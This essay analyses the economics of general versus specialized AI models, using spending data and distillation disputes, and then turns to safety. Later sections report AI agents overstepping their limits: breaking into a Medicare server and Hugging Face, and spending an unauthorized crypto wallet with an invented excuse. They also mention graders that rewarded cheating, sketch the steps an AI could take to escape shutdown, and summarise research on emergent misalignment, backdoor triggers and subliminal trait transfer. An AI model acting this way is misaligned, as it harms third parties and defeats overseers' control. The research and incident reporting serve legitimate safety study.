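A student that often fails can still save money if a stronger model takes over when it does. Suppose a request to a large model costs 1 and a request to a small one costs 0.05. A company tries the small model first, checks the answer, and sends failures to the large model. If the small model succeeds on 70% of requests, the average cost is

0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.35

which saves 65%. The saving depends heavily on the success rate:

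| Small model succeeds on | Average cost | Saving | Large model's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.65 | 35% | 92% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 65% | 86% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 85% | 67% |

When the small model handles 70% of the company's requests, it accounts for only 14% of the spending. Whether small models appear to dominate the company's AI use therefore depends on whether one counts requests or spending.

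These figures assume that the company notices every failure. If its check misses one failure in five, then at a 70% success rate, 6% of all requests end with a wrong answer. The average bill falls to 0.29 because fewer requests reach the large model, so the system looks better to anyone who sees only the bill. But if each wrong answer costs the company k, the true average cost is 0.29 + 0.06k. Once k is more than about 12, using the large model for everything would have been cheaper, assuming it gets these requests right.

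If a large-model request costs two cents, 12 of them cost 24 cents. A support worker paid $20 an hour earns that in about 43 seconds, so even a minor mistake could cancel out the saving. The mistake cost that cancels it out is about 4 requests at a 40% success rate and about 44 at 90%. Overcautious checks also cost money. If the check rejected a tenth of the small model's good answers, the average cost at a 70% success rate would rise from 0.35 to 0.42.

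This arrangement therefore suits work that is easy to check. A company can run a program to see whether it works, but it may not learn that a letter offended a customer until the customer has left.

### If the specialists need a general teacher

Nearly all successful specialized language models so far began as general models, so perhaps general AI should get the credit for them. For a government considering a ban, the more important question is what would happen to specialized models without general ones.

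If large general models became unavailable, the small models already trained from them would keep working, because they have their own parameters. A company that relies on a large model for the tasks its small model fails at would be in trouble immediately. The makers of specialized models would lose more slowly, as jobs changed and nobody could train better small models.

A government could also freeze general AI instead of removing it. MIRI's draft treaty would do roughly this by letting people keep using existing models. Developers could keep training specialized models from the frozen general ones for years. Small models often learn as much from a modest teacher as from the best one, so for many simple tasks they would be little worse under a freeze. The frozen models' knowledge would go out of date, but people could supply new examples. A freeze would do more harm in fields such as law,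 where general models have been improving quickly and specialized ones have had to keep up.

But a frozen teacher is still a general-purpose model. If specialized models did well with one, that would be good evidence for limiting how capable general AI becomes, as Aguirre proposes, but poor evidence that society could do without general AI. Without a teacher, developers would have to rely on examples written by people, which are expensive. DeepSeek also found that models trained directly on such examples consistently did worse than models trained on a good teacher's output.

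A company might instead keep its general model to itself and sell only specialized ones. All its revenue would then count as coming from narrow AI, even though every product depended on the general model. AI companies already routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), although many of those versions are themselves general-purpose. A ban on selling general models would not affect this company's business, but a ban on building them would eventually end it.

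### Who pays for the teacher

Training a teacher takes far more computation than training a student. Suppose a student has a billion parameters and is trained on 100 billion tokens, while its teacher has ten billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion. Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the teacher takes 20 times as much as the student. If the teacher is used to train 100 students, each one's share of that computation is a fifth of what its own training takes. Busbridge and colleagues found that when no teacher exists yet and only one student is needed, ordinary training gives a better model for the same computation.

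Distilling a general model into a small one is cheap today because the general model has other uses. Chatbot subscribers and companies that pay by the token cover much of the general model's cost. Recovering that cost from them becomes harder if competitors can copy the model by training on its answers.

In 2026, American AI companies repeatedly complained that others were distilling their models. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million more (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and described distillation as the core of their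 strategy for developing AI.

If these accounts are right, copying is extremely cheap. The 16 million exchanges would have cost about $320,000, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens. The copier would still need a good starting model and computers to train it, but would avoid much of the expense of finding out how to produce such answers.

Chinese commentators reject the complaints. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used way to compress models and thinks the accusations are meant to hold back China's technology. The American agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in itself but object to its use without permission.

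The public evidence is also incomplete. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI announced in September that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. ByteDance's experience is indirect evidence that distillation helps. In 2023 the company reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

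The dispute affects some of the best examples of specialized AI. Harvey built its legal model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Thomson Reuters built its own on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. If the accusations are true, part of both models' skill may come from American frontier models whose developers received little or nothing for it. The two models' low training costs would then understate what it took to produce them.

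Developers can make copying harder. OpenAI reported in November that in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表*, 2026). But a student model can also learn from ordinary answers. Martindale notes that conversations other people have had with a model and then sold are especially hard to control (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

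A company that sold only specialized models would better protect the general model that trains them, because a competitor who copied a model that reads contracts would get only that skill. But a single skill is also the easiest thing to copy, and in 2023 it took as few as 6,000 examples. The company would have to recover the whole cost of its general model from products that competitors could copy one at a time. If it couldn't, someone else would have to fund the general model, such as a government or a group of the companies that depend on it.

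## What businesses pay for

For now, customers spend heavily on general-purpose models. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Businesses paid this although much cheaper models were available. The spending is better evidence of what they will pay for capability than of how much they value generality, because most of the cheaper models were general-purpose too.

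### Who measures the spending

*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) shows that published estimates of the whole market's size for a single year range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, so they are of little use here. It is easier to measure how companies divide their spending between models, and four organisations have published useful data on that.

Ramp provides company cards and pays invoices, so it can see what its customers spend. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, reports that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in October 2026, up from 67.7%. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reports in its annual report, *2026* (2026), that the companies that make frontier models took 69% of what businesses spent on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Open-weight models had 4% of spending and 19% of usage.

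The two figures of about 69% measure different things. Ramp counts only the most capable models, while Menlo counts what the frontier labs sell, which includes many cheaper models.

Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed executives at large companies for the venture capital firm a16z and found that 78% of the companies regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, 2026). For smaller companies, YipitData's *The AI Cost-Cutting Narrative Is Loud* (2026) reports that Gemini and Anthropic dominate spending through two large cloud providers, and that very little goes to open-weight models.

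| Source | Basis | Sample | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Card payments, invoices and token bills | More than 85,000 American businesses, with many startups and technology firms | Sells software for controlling spending |
| Menlo Ventures | Market estimates | 495 buyers for its 2025 estimate | Invests in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues | Survey answers | 100 senior executives, not chosen at random | Their firm invests in OpenAI |
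| YipitData | Cloud bills | Nearly 3,000 small and medium-sized customers of Amazon's and Google's clouds | Sells data to investors |

Each investor found that a company it had invested in was in the lead. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%, while Menlo put Anthropic's share of spending on direct access to models at 55% and OpenAI's at 31%. The nine months between the two reports may explain more of this difference than bias does. Anthropic was growing quickly, and it also led in Ramp's payment data, with 60.5% of token spending in one week of October.

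All four sources mostly count language models and products built on them, so they barely include narrow AI such as Meta's ranking models and Waymo's driving software. Menlo Ventures (2025) also left out AI features that software companies had added to existing products. A company that trains a small model and runs it on its own computers might not be counted as an AI customer at all. These sources are therefore useful for comparing the products that vendors sell as AI, but not for working out narrow AI's share of the total.

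Spending is also concentrated among a small number of customers. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Firms in that top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee in October, while the median firm spent $16.32. Most of the top 1% are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital funding. If their needs are unusual, the overall pattern of spending is unusual too. Anthropic warns in its share-sale prospectus that lower demand from its largest customers could harm its business. It also lists smaller and cheaper alternatives as a risk.

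### Tokens and dollars

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of spending. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about 87 cents, according to The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek*. A company that split 100 million output tokens evenly between them would spend $2,500 on Fable and about $44 on V4-Pro.

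| Fable's share of tokens | Monthly bill | Fable's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,544 | 98% |
| 10% | $578 | 86% |
| 2% | $185 | 54% |

If the company moves from the first row to the second, it gives Fable four-fifths less work and cuts its bill by 77%, but Fable's share of the bill falls only from 98% to 86%. Someone who looked only at shares of spending might conclude that the company was using its expensive model almost as much as before.

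In general, if a model handles a fraction t of the tokens and costs r times as much per token as the others, its share of spending is

tr / (tr + 1 − t)

The formula can also estimate relative prices from shares of use and spending. Menlo's figures for open-weight models imply that closed models cost about 5.6 times as much for the same amount of use. Among Ramp's customers in September, frontier models accounted for about 45% of tokens and 68% of spending, which implies that they cost about 2.6 times as much per token as the cheaper models.

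Price cuts change these shares even if nobody switches models. If Fable's price halved, its share of the bill in the second row would fall from 86% to 76% with the same division of work.

The average price businesses pay per token also differs from the list price. Ramp's customers paid roughly $10 per million tokens for Fable, a fifth of the list price for output, because the average also includes the text a model reads. Agents reread much of the same text at each step, and providers charge far less for text they have already processed and stored. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) puts the saving on such text at roughly 90%. Longer agent sessions can therefore lower the average price of a token even if no company switches to a cheaper model.

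### Resistance to frontier prices

Many businesses have decided that the best model isn't worth its price. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that companies bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent. It cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. This sample contains even more technology companies than Ramp's usual one, so uptake among other businesses was probably lower. Kharazian took the result as a new upper bound on what businesses will pay.

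But Anthropic's customers could use Opus instead of Fable, and Ramp counts Opus as a frontier model too. Slow sales of one very expensive model are therefore weak evidence about demand for highly capable models in general.

The shift towards cheaper models over the summer is better evidence. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) adds that the September share was still higher than at the start of July, so the share may have been falling from a brief peak. Most of the growth in volume came from cheaper general-purpose models, such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra, made by the same companies as the frontier models. Some businesses had set company-wide defaults that reduced the use of frontier models.

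Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of the industrial company Schneider Electric, says that "you don't always need to use the latest frontier model", as Nolan (2026) reports in *AI's free-for-all era may be coming to an end*.

Prices also fell. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, compares two indexes of what customers pay per token. By late October, one had fallen 54% since May, and the other, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% since February. The decline came partly from customers switching to cheaper models and partly from price cuts. On 22 September, for example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI halved the price of two models for its top business customers (Mills, 2026, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*).

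Businesses responded by using more tokens, but for two months they spent no more on them. Spending on AI then rose 1.65% in October, and frontier models' share of it rose slightly. This was a recent change. Until May, YipitData had found that prices were down only 6% for the year and that large companies were moving more of their work to high-end models.

### Switching from one general model to another

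Lindy sells AI assistants that manage people's email and calendars. By 2026 it was spending more on Anthropic's models, its largest expense, than on wages for its two dozen or so employees. In June its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that it had moved all its work to DeepSeek-V4, which he called "10x cheaper", according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). The Decoder reports that he would return to Anthropic's models if Anthropic cut its prices.

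Lindy's product is less narrow than it may sound, because people write emails about everything from school trips to lawsuits. Crivello replaced one general-purpose model with another because of the price. Other well-known cases are similar. The Next Web reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending, partly by pushing staff towards two Chinese models, and that DoorDash gives simpler work to one of those models. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, uses Fable to plan, open-weight models to do the work and GPT-5.6 Sol to review it.

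| Buyer | What changed | Did it choose something narrower? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy | Moved from Claude to DeepSeek | No |
| Coinbase | Steered staff towards Kimi and GLM | No |
| DoorDash | Gives simpler work to Kimi | No |
| Telnyx | Divides work among several general models | No |
| Many of Ramp's customers | Use more Sonnet and Terra | No |
| Harvey | Trained GLM-5.2 for legal work, with Fable for hard tasks | Partly |
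| Cursor | Trained its Composer model for coding, from Kimi | Partly |

Measuring demand for generality itself would require offering buyers a general model and a narrow one that did their job equally well at the same price. Those who chose the general model would be choosing it for its breadth. Hardly any of the buyers described here had that choice. Lindy chose between general models with different prices, and the companies that declined Fable chose between general models with different levels of capability. Frontier models' 69.5% share of spending therefore mainly measures demand for top capability. If all those buyers switched to DeepSeek, the share would fall to zero, but demand for general-purpose models would be unchanged.

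Much of the argument about Chinese models has the same limitation. In one week of July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. In a survey of 260 decision-makers at American firms with more than 1,000 employees, 47% said they used a Chinese model for at least one purpose. Both numbers come from The Next Web and seem hard to reconcile with YipitData's finding that smaller firms spend almost nothing on open-weight models.

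Differences in method explain some of the gap. A firm that tries Qwen for one small job counts fully in the survey but adds very little to a cloud bill. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices closely. YipitData's panel covers Amazon's and Google's clouds, and The Next Web notes that the main AI services on both did not yet support the Chinese models it discusses, so the panel would miss companies that got them elsewhere.

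Companies also seem to use cheap models to supplement expensive ones. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that bought AI used platforms that provide open-weight models, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Of those businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the typical buyer.

#### Why specialized models are hard to see

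Businesses show some signs of demand for specialized models. Kharazian (2026), in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, gives TypeSafe AI's Jev as an example of a model designed for specific business uses. Jev gained a percentage point of adoption among Ramp's customers within a month, which is fast for a new product, although the figure counts customers and not how much they spend. Kharazian also expects more spending on image and video generators, which are expensive to run and much narrower than a chatbot. Businesses have so far used them mostly for advertising and social media.

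Wang and colleagues found that large companies had turned from fine-tuning to better prompts and routing. Routing sends each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it. That can be a specialized model, but in practice the choice is often among general ones. Startups, by contrast, often use fine-tuned open-weight models.

Specialized models are also so cheap to run that they barely show up in spending data, even when they are successful. Airbnb's small classifier cost about 1% as much to run as a frontier model. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a frontier model, then moves half the work to a specialized model with the same saving. Its bill falls to $505,000, and the specialized model accounts for about 1% of that while doing half the work. A low share of spending is therefore poor evidence that specialized models are unimportant, but it does mean that a company selling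 them may struggle to earn much unless it can charge for the value of the work rather than the computing.

### Why coding takes most of the money

Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Menlo estimates a smaller share for coding products, 44%, or $34 billion of businesses' $77.3 billion in spending on AI applications. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, which probably explains part of the difference. An engineering department may also pay for the models inside the products it builds, so some of the 72% could be for work other than programming.

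Programmers can spend a lot on AI because their agents work through long tasks. SaaStr, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that business users who didn't use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of those who did spent roughly 20 times that, or about $1,500.

Coding's large share of revenue seems to favor narrow AI, since it gives a specialized coding model many customers to share its development cost. Programming also meets the conditions that helped AlphaFold, because there is a huge amount of public code and a computer can test whether a program works. Menlo similarly says that spending is concentrated in coding and chatbots because agents there have room to act and can check their results.

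Cursor's figures suggest that a specialist model can take over much of the work. The company priced building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 if GPT-5.5 did all of it. The cost was $1,339 when the work was split between Composer, Cursor's specialist model, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. However, Cursor sells Composer, and the comparison also changes the frontier model, so Composer may not account for all of the saving.

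But programming requires much more than knowledge of code. Suppose a payroll company asks an agent to update its software for a new overtime rule. The agent has to read the rule, work out which employees it covers, notice that the company's documentation contradicts the program, and write a note that the accounts department can follow. A model with knowledge of only programming languages could make a change that ran without errors but paid people the wrong amount. The next customer might want software for a dental clinic or a freight yard, so a coding agent needs broad knowledge of its customers' businesses as much as of programming.

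Buyers' choices fit this explanation. The frontier labs' own coding agents, which run on general-purpose models, took $24 billion of the $34 billion that Menlo counts. The other $10 billion went to other companies' coding products, some of which also run on frontier models. Even in coding, where high volume and easy checking favour a specialist, most of the money goes to general models. This is probably the best evidence in the spending data that breadth is useful within a single field.

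The coding evidence is not conclusive. The labs train their general models heavily for programming, so customers may be paying for that training rather than for the models' breadth. Subscriptions can also hide the real price. Telnyx ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model under a plan that cost $200 per employee, until Anthropic stopped allowing this. Telnyx's chief executive said that paying by use would have cost about $100,000 a day, so he redesigned the system around cheaper models. Composer 2 and most of its rivals also began as general models, so coding is a better test of how much specialized training adds than of how well a coding model could do without broad training.

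Coding agents can also produce narrow systems. If an accountant asks an agent for a program that matches invoices to payments, the program may then run for years without any AI. The spending is counted under coding even though the accounting department benefits, so a concentration of spending in one department doesn't mean that the value stays there.

### How widely businesses use AI

Outside engineering, customer support has grown fastest among Ramp's customers, from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. The rise may not last, because Ramp had just begun to track departments and a few large buyers could account for much of it. Kharazian thinks that customer service chatbots explain the rise, and that this work suits fast, inexpensive models better than the most capable ones.

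Customer support is a promising market for specialized models because so many customers ask the same things about refunds, passwords and deliveries. In 2025 the largest AI contracts often went to companies other than the model developers, for specialized products such as customer-service agents, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Are we in an AI bubble?*. But such products often use a general-purpose model for a narrow task, and part of the money then goes to that model's developer.

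Menlo estimates that general chatbots and assistants bring in $25 billion, about a third of all spending on applications. This spending is the clearest sign that businesses pay for breadth. In one day, an employee might use the same assistant to translate a letter, find an error in a spreadsheet and prepare for a difficult meeting. A general model saves the most on rare and varied tasks like these, which the employee may not be able to predict.

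Coding and chatbots together make up 76% of application spending. Products for particular industries and departments make up the other 24%, or about $18 billion. Healthcare is one of the largest categories among these, at $3.7 billion. Even if all $18 billion went to products that ran on narrow systems, which is very unlikely, narrow AI would have less than a quarter of this market. The estimate omits narrow AI that businesses built for themselves or bought as part of other software.

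Spending by department and product does not show how many different tasks businesses use AI for, however. A single chatbot subscription can cover hundreds of different tasks, while a thousand subscriptions to a coding tool might cover a few dozen. Spending also gives the most weight to tasks that use many tokens. A programmer's agent may read many files, while a manager can get useful advice on a pay dispute from a single page of text. AI use is therefore probably spread over many more kinds of work than one would infer from spending.

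#### How much autonomy businesses buy

Businesses seem to be paying for agents that people supervise. If agents worked around the clock, about 14% of each week's use would fall on a Sunday. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% for ordinary card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

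A reader of his newsletter pointed out a weakness in this argument. Customers send most of their questions on weekdays, so even an agent that answered every one without supervision would do less work on Sundays. The weekly pattern is therefore only indirect evidence of who is in charge of the work. Still, it is hard to explain why the Sunday share would fall while autonomous work grew quickly, unless most of the growth was in jobs tied to office hours.

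Agents nevertheless do a large share of the work once somebody has started them. Menlo reports that they account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, in which it has invested. An agent can use millions of tokens in the two hours between a programmer giving it a task and reviewing the result. Such agents have more autonomy than Aguirre's tools would, but much less than the unsupervised businesses that Gwern's argument about competition implies. So far, companies have paid for a lot of AI work without giving up control.

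### What businesses would lose without general models

A company's choice of model shows which one it prefers at current prices, but its loss under a ban would depend on what it could use instead. Suppose an email assistant like Lindy's saves a customer work worth $1,000 a year, and that the customer bears the cost of whatever runs it. These numbers are invented:

| System | Value of the work | Cost | Net benefit |
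|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap general model | $1,000 | $30 | $970 |
| Expensive general model | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |
| Set of narrow tools | $400 | $50 | $350 |

The customer chooses the cheap general model and would lose nothing if the expensive one disappeared. It would lose $270 if only the cheap one disappeared and $620 if both did. The customer spends $30 on general AI, so spending is a very poor guide to what it would lose without any. Lindy's switch shows that Lindy could manage without Claude, but not that it could manage without any general model.

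Spending can also overstate how much a company would lose without a frontier model. A company might pay thousands of dollars a month to have Fable sort all its support tickets. If a narrow classifier would sort them almost as well, the company would lose very little by giving up Fable, but the whole bill would still count as demand for a frontier model in Ramp's data. The same company might pay a few hundred dollars for chatbots that help its managers with unusual problems, and find those much harder to replace.

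Some of the spending may also produce little of value. Battery Ventures surveyed 100 senior technology leaders and found that only 16% saw a positive return on more than half of their AI projects. Even that figure is uncertain, because 94% said their organisations had no consistent way to measure such returns. Nolan reports that a consultant told Axios about a client that spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit employees' AI use. It is hard to believe that the client would have lost that much value without the models.

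The summer's price cuts made spending an even worse measure of value. If Opus 5.5 does the same job for 40% less, spending on that job falls even though the model is just as useful.

The switching does show fairly well that many businesses can accept a less capable general model. Companies gave more work to Sonnet, Terra and DeepSeek because these were good enough. That is encouraging for proposals such as Aguirre's, which would limit capability but allow some general-purpose AI. The evidence is weaker for the most demanding customers. More than two-thirds of spending still goes to frontier models, and today's cheap models are often as capable as frontier models of a year or so ago. A capability limit below that level might remove models that many businesses now regard as basic.

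Governments and companies have already cut off access to particular models, though never to all general-purpose ones at once. In June 2026 the American government abruptly ended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos-tier models. JPMorgan removed Claude from the AI tools available to its Hong Kong staff because of Anthropic's licence terms. The disruption started a debate about Europe's dependence on American technology. But the people affected could switch to another general-purpose model, so even a careful study of what they lost would greatly underestimate the loss if no such model were available.

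## Whether leaving out generality leaves out the danger

Giving up general-purpose models would cost businesses and their customers a lot, so a government would need a large gain in safety to justify it. Aguirre expects tool AI to be disruptive and to need careful management, but he says its dangers, unlike those of full AGI, are "risks we can govern, like those of other powerful technologies".

### What an AI would need to escape control

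People lose control of an AI if it pursues something they don't want and they can't stop it. To avoid being switched off, an AI might need to find out who runs its data centre, copy its parameters to another computer, pay for that computer, and mislead the engineer who notices the bill. These steps take planning, knowledge of computers and people, and ways to act in several settings.

A chess engine plans better than any person, but its plans consist only of chess moves. AlphaFold contains a lot of information about proteins, but its output is a set of positions for amino acids. A trading program acts without approval, but only by placing orders. Making these systems better at their tasks wouldn't enable them to do unrelated things, such as renting a server.

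The argument is therefore strong for narrow systems but much weaker for a frontier model that a company uses only in its call centre. That model already has the knowledge and may be able to plan. It lacks only the instructions and the access, which are easy to provide.

Besides loss of control, Aguirre fears that a few giant companies will gain too much power, that AI will disrupt most office work, that more people will be able to make weapons of mass destruction, and that rival powers will go to war over AI. He thinks many of these risks would remain even if developers could make advanced AI reliably do what people want. These risks depend on what people do with AI, so making it narrow might not reduce them much.

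### OpenAI's agents break into websites

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. Then it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public website, without a password.

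The agent retrieved some non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

No narrow system could have done all of this. The agent had to interpret a loosely worded question, work out which organisations might hold the answer, recognise that a site had refused its request, find a security flaw and write commands to exploit it. A program that only downloads published tables would have stopped at the first refusal. It would also have been much less useful, because part of an agent's appeal is that it tries another way when the first one fails.

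*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another case, in which a model paid for something during a test with a cryptocurrency wallet its testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". It needed enough general knowledge to make the payment and to construct an excuse for it.

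OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The most severe, according to the company, was an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks. Training may have encouraged this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks automated graders rewarded earlier cheating because they failed to detect it.

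These incidents support part of the prediction about general agents. Nobody told the agents to break in anywhere, yet they got around obstacles people had deliberately put in place. But they were trying to finish ordinary tasks, and the Medicare case shows no sign of an attempt to gain lasting power or avoid being switched off. The known cases are also rare. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, though such a review could easily miss others.

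Slow detection is more worrying, because people can't correct an agent if they don't know what it has done. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Australia now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

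OpenAI responded by strengthening its security, improving its grading and monitoring, and cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing, but it didn't make its models narrower. The internet restriction would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, so limiting a general model's access can remove some dangers without limiting its abilities. But a customer who wants an agent to research medical spending will usually want it to be online.

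### Why a coding specialist could still be dangerous

Most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department goes to programming, which requires many of the same skills as hacking. Suppose a hotel's booking site crashes when a customer enters a very long name. A coding agent reads the program, reproduces the crash, finds the faulty line and corrects it. An attacker would begin the same way but then try to use the fault to take over the site.

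A company could remove a model's knowledge of law, medicine and history and be left with a coding specialist that is still good at finding security flaws. This model would be narrower than a chatbot but could be more dangerous than many chatbots. It would be less able to choose a target or talk an employee into revealing a password, but a human criminal could do both.

This overlap makes generality a poor measure of danger in the part of the market where businesses spend most. A rule that restricted general chatbots but allowed specialized coding models could do little to reduce the hacking risk.

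### Misuse and accidents with narrow systems

Biological design models are the clearest example of how a narrow system can contribute to a catastrophe. They generate designs for new proteins or genetic sequences with properties a scientist wants, which could lead to better medicines and vaccines. Someone with harmful intentions might use the same ability to make a toxin or a disease more dangerous. The model wouldn't need goals of its own or abilities outside biology.

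The user would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials, so these models probably help trained people most. General-purpose models may help beginners more, because they can explain unfamiliar steps. A general agent could also operate the biological tools for someone who doesn't understand them. Removing the general agent would reduce that risk, but experts could still use the tools.

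Epoch AI reported in 2025 that only about 3% of the 375 biological models it had examined came with any safeguards. Evo 2, which learns from the genomes of many species, is one model with a safeguard. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This made the model worse at working with such viruses, including for researchers who want to make vaccines.

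Aguirre's tiers and MIRI's limit on computation would both let a developer train a small biological model without approval. The two plans are mainly meant to prevent AI that people can't control, so a government that adopted either would need separate rules for biology, such as checks on who can use the most dangerous models and on orders for synthetic DNA.

Narrow systems can also do damage by accident, and speed makes it worse. In 2012 faulty trading software, which wasn't AI, cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company. But the software could only trade, so the damage stopped when people disconnected it. A narrow system in charge of a power grid could do far more harm without any broader abilities, because the harm depends on what the system controls.

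### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a general model for one job can change much more than the skill it is meant to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a hidden security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

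The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight chosen questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model almost never answered that way. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. When they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

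*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the flawed code alone can't be the cause. The model may have learned something closer to "be the kind of assistant that secretly harms users", which applies to every subject.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when that phrase appeared. A company that tested this model without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

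In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with different data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Up to 40% of their models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a small model with half a billion parameters. However, OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely repair an affected model.

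A company is unlikely to train a model on harmful answers on purpose, but it might do so by mistake. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on ten years of letters to customers, many of which mislead people about what their policies cover. The model might become less honest about other things too. Nobody has tested this exact case, and a mixture of good and bad letters would probably have a weaker effect than uniformly bad examples.

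A system like AlphaFold can't go wrong in this way. Bad training data could make its predictions worse, but the problem couldn't spread to conversations, advice or plans, because AlphaFold doesn't produce them. The danger comes from the broad abilities a model keeps after it has been specialized.

#### Traits hidden in a teacher's data

Distillation could also pass on unwanted traits. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on about 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

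The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher they had fine-tuned on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Checking the data would not have revealed the problem, because nothing in it looked harmful.

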